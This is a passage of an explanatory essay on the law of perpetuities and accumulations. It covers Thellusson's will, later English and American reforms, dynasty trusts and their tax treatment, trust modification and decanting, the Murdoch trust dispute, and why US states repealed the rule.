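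The remainder, about £600,000, went to trustees, who had to reinvest all the income in land until the death of the last survivor among Thellusson's sons, grandsons and grandsons' children who were alive or in the womb when he died. There were nine such people, including unborn twins. The trustees would then divide the estate into three shares, one for the eldest male descendant of each son. If there was no such descendant, everything would go towards paying off the national debt. No one alive at Thellusson's death could receive any of the accumulated fund.

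Money at 5 per cent compound interest doubles about every fourteen years, so it grows roughly thirtyfold in seventy. On that basis the lowest estimate put before the court was more than £19 million. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) gives £38.4 million as the upper end of one well-known forecast. Some people thought so much land in one family's hands would threaten the state. Established landowners also had a more personal worry, because Thellusson's sons had already begun buying their way into politics, and the eldest became a peer in 1806.

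The family went to court nine months after the death. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will "so unkind and so illiberal" that he did not blame them for trying to overturn it. But he upheld it in 1799 because all nine people were alive or conceived at the start, and the estate would vest as soon as the last of them died. He said it was not his place to make new law.

On appeal in 1805, the family's lawyers objected that Thellusson had measured the period by the lives of people with no stake in the fund. The House of Lords replied that this did not make the period any longer. Lord Eldon also held that a testator could have income accumulated for as long as he could lawfully keep property from vesting.

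In 1752 a Scottish court had struck down a comparable scheme. John M'Culloch, a landowner in Galloway, had ordered trustees to save most of his rents for sixty years after he and his wife were dead, and to buy more land with the money for later generations. The judges rejected the scheme because his immediate heirs would meanwhile "starve". Scotland had no rule against perpetuities, so its judges could ask whether an owner was misusing his property. English judges instead applied a rule about time, which Thellusson's lawyers had kept within.

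Loughborough then changed the law as a politician. He introduced the bill that became the Accumulations Act 1800, telling the Lords that conveyancers had already received requests for more wills like Thellusson's. The Act allowed a settlor to have income saved up for only one of four periods:

1. the settlor's own life;
2. 21 years from the settlor's death;
3. the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at that death;
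4. the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income if they were an adult.

After that, the income went to whoever would have received it if the settlor had not ordered it to be saved. The Act made exceptions for the payment of debts, provision for children and the produce of timber. It did not apply to Thellusson's trust, as he had asked in his will that Parliament leave his arrangements alone.

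The trust ended when the last of the nine died in 1856. Even over those fifty-nine years, the estate would have grown to more than £10 million at 5 per cent interest. According to the Scottish Law Commission, it was worth little more than half a million pounds in 1859, roughly what Thellusson had left. The litigation had produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. In 1831 Lord Brougham told the House of Lords that the estate's annual income had risen only from close to £20,000 at the start to about £22,000. He sarcastically praised the Court of Chancery for preventing the accumulation that had once frightened everybody.

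Sitkoff concludes that the fear was misplaced. He argues that a trust can gather a disproportionate share of wealth only if it outperforms all other investments, which he considers nearly impossible. He adds that trusts of the period also suffered from cautious investment, fees and court supervision. His first argument goes too far, because an owner who reinvests every penny will gain on owners who earn the same return and spend some of it. Thellusson's failure is good evidence that lawyers and poor management could consume the gains from saving, but weaker evidence that a cheap, well-run trust would fail in the same way.

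The scheme caused alarm in America too. A Pennsylvania judge said in 1849 that such a trust could "draw into its vortex all the property in the state". Several states copied the 1800 Act, and New York passed a stricter law. That hostility faded in the twentieth century. In 1941 a federal appeals court held in *Gertman v. Burdick* that American common law allowed income to accumulate for as long as the perpetuity period. Most states with a statute on accumulation now use the same limit, so Thellusson's will would be valid in those states.

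### Leach's attack and the reforms

By the middle of the twentieth century, critics thought that the rule struck down too many harmless gifts. Leach praised it in 1951, but a year later he called it a "technicality-ridden legal nightmare" and wrote about a "reign of terror" and a "slaughter of the innocents". The innocents were people like Joan, who lost a sensible gift because a lawyer had written 25 instead of 21. Gray himself had said that nearly all lawyers who drafted wills had broken the rule or come close to breaking it. The Supreme Court of California accepted the rule's difficulty as an excuse in *Lucas v. Hamm* (1961) and ruled that a lawyer who broke it in a will had not been negligent.

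The rule also allowed arrangements it might have been expected to prevent. It did not apply to vested interests, even if the owner would have to wait a century for possession, and Thellusson's plan complied with it completely. Yet it invalidated contingent interests under trusts even when the trustees could sell the property at any time and it therefore remained marketable. Courts extended the rule to commercial rights such as options to buy land, and the Irish Law Reform Commission's *Rule against Perpetuities and Cognate Rules* (2000) recommended abolishing it partly because it obstructed harmless business deals.

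Most reported cases involved drafting mistakes rather than attempts to found a dynasty, which partly supports Leach. But people who wanted a dynasty had lawyers who knew the limit and kept within it, so their wills seldom reached a court. The cases therefore show how much the rule harmed badly advised families, but not how much long-term control it prevented. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff report that most scholars thought the rule broadly stopped people from tying up property for too long.

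One solution was for drafters to add a saving clause, which kept an overlooked mistake from invalidating the trust. Families whose lawyers left the clause out still needed help from legislators.

Leach favoured "wait and see", a reform that Pennsylvania had adopted in 1947. Under it, a court waits to see what happens instead of ruling on what might happen. Agnes's gift at 25 would not be void from the start, and if Joan reached that age in 2022 she would receive the money. The gift would fail only if it became clear that no child of Peter's could qualify in time. Leach had taken up the idea while lecturing at Oxford, where he wanted something provocative enough to keep his students awake.

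Lewis Simes, the property scholar who defended the freedom to disinherit, opposed the wait-and-see approach. He complained that nobody would know for years whether a gift was valid, and that it was unclear whose lives the court should wait for. He also feared that the approach would strengthen dead-hand control and eventually end the rule against perpetuities. Dukeminier and Krier think the first two problems proved minor but that he was right about the third.

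The Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities, a model law of 1986, was meant to make waiting simpler. A gift is valid if it passes the old test or vests within ninety years of its creation. Otherwise, a judge rewrites it to come as close as possible to the donor's plan. The drafters chose ninety years as a rough average of what the old period would have allowed. About half the states adopted some version of the law.

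Dukeminier and Krier regret the change from lives in being to ninety years. Measuring the period by lives made it clear that the limit had to do with the people a settlor could know, whereas ninety is just a number and is easily replaced with a larger one. Florida raised its period from ninety years to 360 in 2001, and other states abandoned the limit on trusts altogether. Lawrence Waggoner, who led the drafting of the model law, had argued that most gifts would vest long before the ninety years were up and that the unused time did no harm. That is true of the gifts Leach wanted to save, which broke the rule by mistake, but a settlor who wants long control can plan to use all ninety years. Still, the model law gave up less than its critics suggest, because settlors could already use the twelve-healthy-babies clause to measure the period by the lives of strangers.

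Britain also moved to fixed periods. The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 1964 reformed the rule, though some accounts wrongly say it repealed it. For gifts made from 16 July 1964, a settlor could choose a fixed period of up to eighty years instead of lives plus 21 years. The Act introduced wait and see, and it let courts save a gift to a group by leaving out the members who would have made it void. It also added two more periods for which a settlor could direct that income be saved.

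The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, which applies to England and Wales, replaced all this for new trusts from 6 April 2010. The period is now 125 years, and a settlor cannot substitute another, according to the notes to the Act. Wait and see still applies. The Law Commission had proposed 125 years because it was probably the longest period a drafter could get from a royal lives clause. Options and other commercial rights over property are now outside the rule, according to a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press. The Act also relaxed the limit that Parliament had imposed because of Thellusson, so that trustees could save up income for the full 125 years, more than twice as long as Thellusson's trustees had (Mondaq, *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 Update*, 2010).

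## Dynasty trusts and how their terms are changed

A dynasty trust is a private trust for a family's descendants that its settlor intends to last for centuries or forever, as most American states now allow. An heir may have no right to any money until a trustee decides to pay some out, and so can have less than the holder of an entail, who had the land and its rents.

### Building the trust

Suppose Agnes is an American widow with $15 million she does not need. She wants it to support Peter, Joan and their descendants for as long as there are any, and she does not want any of them to own it.

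Agnes's lawyer first chooses a state. She lives in New York, which still limits how long a trust can last, but she can appoint a trustee in South Dakota, where a trust can last forever, or in Nevada, where the limit is 365 years. If she chooses South Dakota, no generation can count on receiving the capital outright.

The trustee will probably be a bank or trust company, which holds the assets, invests them, files the tax returns and makes the payments. Peter cannot overrule it. Traditionally he could not replace it either, unless it had been dishonest or committed a serious breach of trust. Sitkoff reports the complaint that this rule protects high fees and timid management. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law for the states, a judge may remove a trustee if all the beneficiaries agree and the change is good for them and does not conflict with an important purpose of the settlor.

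Agnes then gives the trustee discretion to pay income or capital to any of her descendants, in whatever amounts it thinks right. Peter can object if the trustee acts in bad faith, but neither he nor his creditors can demand $50,000 a year.

A spendthrift clause goes further by preventing Peter from selling or pledging his interest and his creditors from seizing it, even if the trust promises him fixed payments. Suppose it promises him $100,000 a year, and he injures a cyclist who wins $2 million in court. She could otherwise try to collect from the trustee, but the clause makes her wait until the money reaches Peter. The Uniform Trust Code makes exceptions for a beneficiary's spouse and children but not for accident victims. A Pennsylvania court explained in 1909 that such clauses protect "the donor's right of property" and have nothing to do with concern for the beneficiary. That is an odd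 reason to turn away the cyclist, since she never agreed to lend Peter anything and her claim would cost Agnes nothing after her death.

Agnes may also give certain powers over the trust to a trust protector, someone other than the trustee. These powers might include dismissing the bank, moving the trust to another state or rewriting some of its terms. A protector can free the heirs from a bad trustee, but can also remove one who has been generous to them.

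In a directed trust, Agnes divides the trustee's job. The bank holds the assets and keeps the accounts, while an investment adviser tells it what to buy and a committee tells it whom to pay. An AI system could one day take over one of these roles. Dividing the job lets Agnes keep the family company under the control of people who know it, but makes it harder for the heirs to hold anyone responsible. In many states, a bank that follows the adviser's directions is liable only for wilful misconduct, so if the investments fail, Peter has to sue the adviser, who may have much less money than the bank.

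Finally, Agnes can attach conditions to the payments. She might have the trust match whatever Joan earns, stop payments to anyone who fails a drug test, or require a prenuptial agreement. Some settlors also disinherit any heir who takes the trustee to court, even over mismanagement. Courts and legislatures disagree about how far to enforce these clauses, since an heir who risks disinheritance by suing has little protection against the trustee.

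Most of these parts help the heirs as well as restricting them. Peter cannot sell the trust property, but he also cannot lose it in a divorce or a failed business. The harm to outsiders and to heirs with a careless trustee is clearer. Hofri-Winogradow's *The Stripping of the Trust* describes two decades in which trust law shed many of the rules that held negligent trustees liable, protected vulnerable beneficiaries and kept settlors from avoiding their creditors.

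### The tax that made it worthwhile

The federal estate tax applies when someone dies owning more than an exempt amount. The top rate has been 40 per cent since 2013. If Agnes leaves her money to Peter outright, and he leaves it to Joan, the government can tax it at each death.

Families once avoided the second tax by giving Peter only an income for life. He owned no capital when he died, so there was nothing in his estate to tax. Congress closed this gap with the generation-skipping transfer (GST) tax, enacted in its present form in 1986. Waggoner (2014), in *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts*, describes three events that trigger it:

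- Peter's interest in the trust ends and the property passes to Joan's generation.
- The trustee pays Joan from the trust while Peter is still alive.
- Agnes gives money directly to Joan.

The GST tax is a flat tax at the highest estate tax rate, which would make dynasty trusts unattractive if there were no exemption. Everyone has one, and property it covers stays free of the tax however much it grows. The exemption was $1 million in 1986. The U.S. Code's *GST exemption* (2024) section now sets it equal to the estate tax exemption, which rose to $15 million per person for 2026, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill* page. A couple can therefore put $30 million into an exempt trust. The exemption rises with inflation and will be $15.48 million per person in 2027, according to Almazora's *2027 tax brackets* (2026).

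Congress put no time limit on the exemption, because in 1986 nearly every state still had a rule against perpetuities. According to Waggoner, legislators relied on that rule to end the exemption after about a century, and bankers and lawyers then persuaded the states to abandon the rule. A settlor can also shelter more than the exempt amount by giving the trust a life insurance policy, because the policy is worth much less when the trustee receives it than when it pays out.

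Suppose Agnes puts $15 million into an exempt trust, and it grows at 4 per cent a year after inflation for 100 years. With no tax and no payments to anyone, the trust would then hold $15 million × 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about $758 million in today's money. If the family instead owned the money outright and paid 40 per cent of it in tax at each of three deaths, it would keep 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent, of that sum, about $164 million. The table puts the deaths 25 years apart, but their timing does not affect the final figure.

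| Years | Exempt trust | Owned outright, after tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15 million | $15 million |
| 25 | $40 million | $24 million |
| 50 | $107 million | $38 million |
| 75 | $284 million | $61 million |
| 100 | $758 million | $164 million |

The example leaves out payments to the heirs. If the trustee paid them 3 per cent of the fund every year, the fund would grow at only 1 per cent a year and reach about $41 million. That would still be more than four times as much as a taxed fund making the same payments, but not a great fortune by the standards of rich families.

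The comparison also ignores the tax exemptions of later generations. Suppose Agnes and each of her descendants have two children, who inherit equally, and everyone can leave $15 million in today's money free of tax. If the heirs have no other wealth, the family would own about $476 million after a century without the trust. This reduces the trust's advantage from $594 million to $282 million, and larger families would lose even less to tax. Congress could raise or lower the exemption, which was $5 million in 2011.

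Fees may matter as much as tax. If the trust paid 1 per cent a year more in fees than the heirs would have paid on their own, it would reach $288 million, well below what the heirs would have kept under those later exemptions. Capital gains tax also favours outright ownership. When Joan inherits shares from Peter, she is normally taxed only on gains after his death, while gains on shares in an exempt trust are generally measured from the original cost. The GST exemption is therefore most valuable to families whose wealth exceeds the ordinary exemptions and to those who can keep their fees low.

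### A hundred thousand beneficiaries

The number of people who share a dynasty trust also compounds. Waggoner assumes that each couple has two children, that generations are 25 years apart, and that three generations are alive at any time. The settlor starts with two children and four grandchildren.

| Years after the trust begins | Living beneficiaries | Youngest generation's genetic share from the settlor |
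|---|---|---|
| 100 | 112 | 1.6% |
| 150 | about 450 | 0.4% |
| 250 | more than 7,000 | 0.02% |
| 350 | about 114,500 | 0.002% |

After about 300 years, a descendant is no more closely related to the settlor than a random stranger. Waggoner notes that if Samuel Hinckley, who died in Massachusetts in 1662, had set up a dynasty trust, its beneficiaries would now include Barack Obama's family and the Bushes.

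These projections depend heavily on the birth rate. With 1.6 children per couple, close to the current American figure, the same method gives roughly 4,600 beneficiaries after 350 years instead of 114,500. Marriages between distant cousins would reduce the number further, as Waggoner accepts, though longer lives would increase it. Even 4,600 beneficiaries are far more than any settlor could have in mind.

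If each couple has two children, the number of beneficiaries grows by about 2.8 per cent a year. A fund that earns 4 per cent a year will therefore have less and less capital per beneficiary unless the trustee pays out no more than about 1.2 per cent a year.

Each beneficiary can sue the trustee, who may pay only people who qualify and must treat them impartially. At first, the trustee of Agnes's trust can ask Peter and Joan what they need. After 250 years, it has to keep track of thousands of people who have mostly never heard of one another and decide whose tuition or medical bills to pay. It also has to decide who counts as a descendant. A trust written in 1650 could not have provided sensibly for adopted children, whom English law first recognised in 1926, or for children born to a surrogate mother. The bank that Agnes chose will probably have merged or failed long before the 250 years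 are over.

A trustee can divide the fund into a separate trust for each branch of the family. Waggoner calls this a change in form only, since the total number of beneficiaries is the same. That seems to underrate the change, because a trust with nine beneficiaries and its own trustee is much easier to run than one with thousands, although dividing the money also multiplies the fixed costs. Some trusts offer a more complete solution by letting each descendant direct a share of the capital to his or her own children. Descendants who use this power lose the tax exemption on that share, which discourages its use.

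### Changing the terms

Under English law, the beneficiaries of a trust can end it and divide the property, whatever the settlor wanted, if they are all adults, of sound mind and in agreement. American courts rejected this rule in *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889). Wilbur Claflin had left money in trust for his son Adelbert, who was to receive $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. Once he was 21, Adelbert asked for everything. Nobody else had any claim to the money, but the Massachusetts court refused because his father's "intentions ought to be carried out".

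Under the Claflin doctrine, a court will end or change a trust after the settlor's death only if every beneficiary consents and the change does not defeat a "material purpose" of the settlor. Both conditions are hard for a dynasty trust to meet. Many of its beneficiaries are not yet born, so a parent or court-appointed guardian must consent for them. Courts have also often treated a spendthrift clause as proof that the settlor wanted the trust to continue, so this standard clause can protect all the trust's other terms from change. Judges sometimes compromise by releasing part of a fund that has grown larger than its purpose requires, according to Lynda Wray Black's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

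A second doctrine, equitable deviation, lets a court change a trust's terms when something the settlor did not foresee would defeat the trust's purposes. Joseph Pulitzer's will forbade his trustees to sell their shares in the company that published the *New York World*. By 1931 the paper's losses threatened the whole inheritance, and a New York judge allowed the sale, reasoning that Pulitzer's main purpose was to provide for his family. Courts traditionally used this doctrine to change only administrative terms, such as what the trustees could sell, not who received the money.

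The Uniform Trust Code relaxes these rules. A judge may change who gets what and how the trustee manages the fund if unforeseen circumstances make that necessary to the trust's purposes. The judge may also approve a change that some beneficiaries oppose if it protects their interests, and may alter the terms to achieve the settlor's tax aims. But the Code keeps the material purpose test. The 2003 Restatement of trust law would let a judge set aside a material purpose if the beneficiaries had a good enough reason, but Sitkoff calls this controversial, and the Code does not allow it. By 2024, 36 states had adopted at least part of the uniform trust laws (Gad and Skinner, 2025, *Unexpected Implications of Trust Modifications and Decanting*).

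Courts can refuse to change a trust even when nobody objects. Katherine Shadek, a beneficiary, asked a Delaware court to convert an old trust run entirely by its trustee into a directed trust. The judge refused because the settlor had chosen to put a trustee in charge (*In re Trust Under Will of Wallace B. Flint*, Laster, 2015).

Families can avoid such hearings because the Code lets the trustee and beneficiaries sign a binding settlement out of court on matters such as the trustee's pay, the meaning of an unclear term or moving the trust to another state. The settlement cannot violate a material purpose of the trust or include anything a court could not have approved. In practice, there may be nobody to check this, because everyone who could complain has signed or had a parent sign for them.

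The most powerful method is decanting, in which a trustee moves the property of one trust into another with different terms. Suppose Agnes's trust lets the bank pay any amount of capital to Joan. If the bank can give Joan $5 million outright, the argument goes, it can also give the same amount to the trustee of a new trust for her benefit. The new trust might name a different protector, drop an outdated condition or follow the law of another state. More than half the states have statutes that allow decanting, usually without a judge's approval, unless the settlor has forbidden it. The trustee still owes duties to the beneficiaries, and the statutes restrict which terms it can change.

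Decanting can also add restrictions that go against the wishes of an heir or the interests of people with claims on the heir. Paul Ferri Jr. could withdraw most of the capital from a trust his father had set up for him. While his wife was divorcing him, the trustees moved the assets into a new trust that gave him no such right. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in *Ferri v. Powell-Ferri* (2017) that the original trust's terms allowed this.

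### The dead hand paradox

In *Trust Alteration and the Dead Hand Paradox* (2023), the American law professors Jeffrey Pennell and Reid Kress Weisbord argue that the more specific a settlor's restrictions are, the less well they tend to last. David Horton's review in Jotwell gives two examples. A trust that must pay its income to a beneficiary can disqualify her from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, just when she develops an expensive illness. A trust that forbids the sale of a company's shares can leave the family with nothing if the company fails. In such cases, judges and trustees have good reason to depart from the settlor's instructions.

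If Agnes tells her trustee to "support my descendants as the trustee thinks best", the instruction can survive almost any change in the family or the economy, but it leaves the decisions to people she will never meet. "Pay Joan's eldest son $40,000 a year if he farms at Millbrook" gives her much more control, but it could become useless if a drought or a new motorway ended farming there, or if Joan had no children. A settlor who wants lasting control therefore has to let other people make many of the decisions.

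The pattern is plausible, but it has exceptions. Some specific terms are easy to follow and unlikely to become obsolete, like the condition that kept Paul Smith's College from changing its name. Settlors can also write instructions for many circumstances, but this makes the document longer and leads to more disputes over its meaning. The American dynasty trusts that started the recent boom are only a few decades old, so the prediction about how their terms will age is largely untested.

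In a proposal that Black reviews, Richard Ausness, another law professor, would let a settlor's specific terms bind only the first generation of beneficiaries, whom the settlor knew. Grandchildren and later descendants could change or end the trust without going to court, and any who preferred the old terms could keep their share in a separate trust. Hobhouse drew a similar line between the people a settlor could know and those he could not. Ausness's proposal would defeat most of the purpose of a dynasty trust, since Joan could take her share and spend it.

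### Making old trusts longer

The tools for changing a trust can also extend its life. Many twentieth-century trusts have an end date only because the rule against perpetuities required one. After a state abolishes the rule, a trustee may ask a court to remove the date, arguing that the settlor would have chosen a perpetual trust if the law had allowed it.

Weisbord (2015), in *Trust Term Extension*, argues that courts should refuse to extend the terms of existing trusts after a state repeals the rule against perpetuities. Sergio Pareja's review in Jotwell gives the arguments on both sides. Supporters of extension say that repeal was an unforeseen change of circumstances, and that courts already alter trusts to save tax. They add that the law should not treat settlors worse for creating their trusts before repeal, and that a state that repeals the rule shows that it favours perpetual trusts.

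The main objection is that extending a trust can deprive beneficiaries of their inheritance, even though the doctrine is meant to carry out the settlor's plan. Suppose Joan is to receive $5 million outright when her father dies. If the trustee extends the trust, she will instead receive payments for life, and the capital will be kept for unborn descendants whom the settlor never named. Weisbord also warns that nobody can reliably tell what a settlor would have done under a different law, and that trust companies have a financial interest in extensions because they earn fees for as long as a trust lasts.

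Weisbord has the better argument. A settlor who wrote an end date may have welcomed the limit or never thought about it, and the settlor's silence is a poor reason to take $5 million from a living person. Pareja would allow an extension, if at all, only when every beneficiary gives informed consent. That would protect Joan but still let her generation and the trustee tie up the money for people who had no say.

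### The Murdoch family trust

Rupert Murdoch created a trust in 1999 as part of his divorce from his second wife, Anna. It held the family's shares in the media business that later became Fox Corporation and News Corp, with roughly 40 per cent of the shareholder votes in each. Murdoch controlled four of the trust's eight votes, and his four eldest children, Prudence, Elisabeth, Lachlan and James, had one each. His votes would disappear when he died, leaving the four children with equal power. His two youngest daughters, Grace and Chloe, shared in the money but had no vote.

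By 2023 Lachlan was running both companies, and his father feared that the other three would outvote Lachlan and soften Fox News's conservative politics. The trust was irrevocable, but Murdoch could amend it if he acted in good faith and for the sole benefit of his heirs. He asked a court in Nevada, whose law governed the trust, to approve an amendment giving Lachlan lasting control. Murdoch argued that this would benefit all six children, because a change in Fox's politics would reduce the value of the business they shared. Prudence, Elisabeth and James opposed him.

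The court held closed hearings in Reno in September 2024. That December the probate commissioner, Edmund Gorman, recommended that the court reject the amendment. According to the New York Times, which obtained the sealed decision, Gorman found that Murdoch and Lachlan had acted in bad faith. He called the plan a "carefully crafted charade" to make Lachlan's position permanent, whatever the effect on the companies or the other heirs.

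The case reverses the usual problem of dead-hand control, because the settlor was alive and wanted to change his instructions, while the beneficiaries relied on the terms he had agreed to 25 years earlier. The equal votes had also been part of a bargain with Anna, who wanted to protect her children. If Murdoch could have changed the votes whenever he liked, making the trust irrevocable would have done little to protect her or them. But the 1999 terms also gave one vote to each of four people and provided no good way to resolve a permanent disagreement among them.

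The family settled the dispute in September 2025. According to the New York Times, Prudence, Elisabeth and James each gave up their interests for about $1.1 billion, which the family funded partly by selling shares. New trusts for Lachlan, Grace and Chloe hold the remaining stake. The old trust was due to end in 2030, but Lachlan will now control the family's votes until 2050.

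## Why American states let trusts last for ever

Idaho abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts in 1957, Wisconsin in 1969 (though it may never have had the rule) and South Dakota in 1983. Any American with a fortune in shares or bonds could then have set up a perpetual trust by appointing a trustee in one of these states, but few people seem to have tried. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff could not establish why the three states acted. In South Dakota, a bank vice-president and a lawyer testified for repeal, which suggests that someone in the trust business expected it to bring in customers.

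Demand for perpetual trusts came after Congress enacted the generation-skipping transfer (GST) tax in 1986, because a trust within the tax's exemption escapes federal transfer taxes for as long as state law lets it last. Raymond Young, a Boston lawyer, had warned a congressional committee in 1984 that banks and lawyers would sell the exemption as "a specially created opportunity", but even he assumed that the rule against perpetuities would eventually end these trusts. Trust companies in South Dakota were soon advertising to estate planners in other states that South Dakota had no such rule, though most lawyers did not write about the idea until the 1990s.

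Delaware made abolishing the rule against perpetuities respectable. Its banks and trust companies already held 2 per cent of the trust assets known to federal regulators in 1986, eight times the state's share of the population. Its legislators had already loosened the rule in 1933, with a statute that started a new perpetuity period whenever a beneficiary used a power to pass trust property on in further trust, so a family could keep a trust going indefinitely. Congress took away the benefit by taxing anyone who did this with a trust made in or after 1942. In 1995 Delaware abolished the rule for all trust property except land. The official summary of the bill included a complaint that Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had gained "a competitive advantage over Delaware", and a promise of the state's "continued vigilance" in defending its trust business.

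Other states followed quickly. The table combines the dates that Sitkoff and Schanzenbach collected with the list that Waggoner published in 2014.

| Date | States newly allowing trusts to last for ever or for centuries |
|---|---|
| Before 1986 | Idaho, Wisconsin, South Dakota |
| 1995 | Delaware |
| By the end of 2000 | Alaska, Arizona, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Rhode Island |
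| By late 2005 | Colorado, Florida, Missouri, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire, Utah, Virginia, Wyoming |
| By 2014 | Alabama, Kentucky, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Tennessee |

That makes 27 states and the District of Columbia. Georgia has since adopted a limit of 360 years, Connecticut 800 and Texas 300, which brings the number of states to at least 30.

State legislators loosened the rule against perpetuities in several ways. Some repealed it outright, and others exempted trusts whose trustees have power to sell the property. Utah and Wyoming kept a limit but set it at 1,000 years. Some states kept the rule as a default but let settlors opt out. John Chipman Gray would have found this last approach absurd, since he wrote that the rule's whole object was "to defeat intention".

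Besides appointing a South Dakota trustee, Agnes should write into the trust that the state's law governs it and give the trustee custody of her investments. These connections make courts elsewhere more likely to respect her choice of law. Most modern fortunes can be moved this way because they consist of financial assets, which an owner can transfer in a day. The scheme would have been little use to an English landowner, whose estate could not be moved.

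### How much money moved

New York bankers complained for years that they were losing billions of dollars to other states, but nobody had measured the loss. In the 1990s the English Law Commission considered studying the economic effects of the rule against perpetuities, but dropped the idea for lack of data. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found usable data in the annual reports that banks and trust companies must send to federal regulators. These reports give the number and total value of the personal trusts each institution manages. They compiled the figures by state for 1985 to 2003, during which 17 states came to offer perpetual trusts with the new tax advantage.

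Share prices rose for most of that period and trusts grew everywhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The study therefore used difference-in-differences. Suppose trust assets rise by $10 billion in a state after it repeals the rule, and by $4 billion over the same years in states that keep it. With this method, researchers assume that $4 billion of the growth would have happened anyway and attribute the other $6 billion to repeal. That is reasonable only if the two groups of states would otherwise have grown alike, so the study also adjusted for population, income and other changes in trust law.

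Repeal raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, when the average state had $19 billion. A separate estimate in percentage terms put the increase at about 20 per cent. The average trust grew by roughly $200,000 while the number of trusts hardly changed, so the repealing states were attracting a small number of large fortunes. The effect grew gradually and peaked about ten years after repeal, which is consistent with lawyers needing time to learn about perpetual trusts and persuade clients to create them.

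Multiplying $6 billion by 17 states gives roughly $100 billion, about a tenth of all the trust assets in the 2003 reports. This is the best-known figure in the debate, but it is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of $11 billion to $200 billion. Allowing each state its own growth trend lowered the estimate to about $4 billion per state. Some of the simpler estimates also lost statistical significance after adjustment for the correlation between one year's figures and the next in the same state. The direction of the effect seems well established, but its size seems much less certain.

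The $100 billion also does not measure the money in perpetual trusts. Some of the new accounts were far larger than the tax exemption, probably because rich clients who opened a perpetual trust brought their other trust business too, to get lower fees. But the reports leave out private companies that manage a single family's trusts. Waggoner notes that these companies suit families worth at least $200 million, the families one would expect to want a dynasty trust.

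How much a state gained from repealing the rule against perpetuities depended on its income tax. Some states taxed a trust's income just because its trustee was there, even if the settlor and all the beneficiaries lived elsewhere. States that repealed the rule but kept this tax saw no measurable gain. States that repealed it and did not tax such trusts gained about $14 billion each on one estimate, or $7.5 billion after adjusting for an odd result in the same calculation.

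An ordinary trust pays out most of its income, and the beneficiaries pay tax on it where they live. A dynasty trust has a reason to keep its income, because money inside the exempt fund stays free of transfer tax, but the trust must then pay income tax on what it keeps. A settlor who is already hiring a trustee in another state may as well choose one that does not tax this income.

Individual states fit the pattern. Illinois repealed the rule against perpetuities in 1998 and did not tax outsiders. Within two years its average trust had grown from $1.4 million to nearly $2.5 million. Wisconsin, which had allowed perpetual trusts for decades but taxed outsiders until 1999, fell behind. Maryland repealed the rule in the same year as Illinois but kept its tax, and never caught up with Delaware. These comparisons cannot rule out other causes, since Chicago was a major banking centre long before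 1998. Still, leaving out Delaware, Alaska, Massachusetts and Rhode Island together hardly changed the main estimate, and the growth in account size remained when Illinois was left out.

### Who gained

It is not obvious why states competed for trusts, because only the states that did not tax trust money attracted it. No state charges a fee for creating a private trust either, so state treasuries could gain only indirectly, from taxes on the bankers and lawyers who got more work.

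Sitkoff and Schanzenbach conclude that those bankers and lawyers were behind the repeals. Trustees charging ordinary rates would earn perhaps $1 billion a year on $100 billion in trust funds. In 2004 the Northern Trust Company in Chicago charged $28,500 a year for a $3 million trust and $67,500 for a $10 million one. A perpetual trust can pay such fees for ever.

Legislative records support the view that states repealed the rule against perpetuities to compete for trust business. The New Jersey Bankers Association sponsored that state's repeal, and the bill's stated purpose was to let banks offer "dynasty trusts" as their competitors in other states did. Arizona's senate staff described its law as an effort to retain local customers. The law professor Joel Dobris summed up the politics: "When the bankers want something, they get it." Dukeminier and Krier worried that states were abandoning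 the rule with little thought about whether it was still useful, and hardly any legislature debated the question. Taxpayers a century away and beneficiaries not yet born stood to lose, but no one lobbied for them.

Competition then spread to other parts of trust law. Under the traditional rule, people cannot protect their own money from creditors by putting it in a trust for themselves. If a surgeon did so and later injured a patient, the patient could collect damages from the trust. In 1997 Alaska became the first state to let such a trust protect the money from the patient's claim. A New York trust lawyer, his brother and an Alaska lawyer had come up with the idea on a fishing trip, and the brother later ran the Alaska Trust Company. Delaware copied the law within months, and at least seven states had similar laws by 2005. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach could not tell whether these laws had attracted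 much money, which suggests that legislators would act on the hope of new business as well as on evidence of it.

South Dakota shows how much trust business a small state could attract. In 1985 its average trust held $228,000, against $393,000 nationally. By 1998 the state's average had reached the national one, and its governor had set up a task force to keep the state "a highly desirable jurisdiction in which to locate trusts". According to state figures, South Dakota's trust companies held $814 billion at the end of 2024, more than $850,000 for every resident. That total includes many trusts that will end within a few decades, and nobody knows how much of it is in perpetual trusts.

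### Did settlors want control or a tax saving?

Rich Americans may have set up perpetual trusts because they wanted lasting control over their property, like the landowners who created entails and strict settlements, or they may have wanted to save tax and accepted perpetual control in return. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff tried to separate the two motives by looking at the years before 1986, when perpetual trusts were available but had no special tax advantage. If settlors wanted perpetual control for its own sake, Idaho and Wisconsin, which allowed these trusts, should have had more trust business than similar states.

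States that allowed perpetual trusts before the generation-skipping transfer (GST) tax did not gain a clear advantage in trust business. Researchers compared trust assets per resident across the states from 1969 to 1984, adjusting for population and income. Idaho did clearly better than only three states and worse than sixteen. Wisconsin did better than twenty-three, mostly in the South and the Great Plains, but worse than six, and its average trust was small for a state of its size and income. South Dakota's trust business did not jump after the state repealed its rule against perpetuities in 1983. The researchers conclude that the GST tax caused the rise of the perpetual trust.

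The evidence has serious gaps. Only three states had repealed the rule. Idaho and Wisconsin had done so before the figures begin, so the figures cannot show what changed after repeal. Both states also taxed outsiders' trusts, and an earlier study by the same authors had shown that such a tax could wipe out the gain from repeal. South Dakota did not tax outsiders, but its law was only three years old when Congress changed the tax rules, and regulators changed how they collected the figures during those three years.

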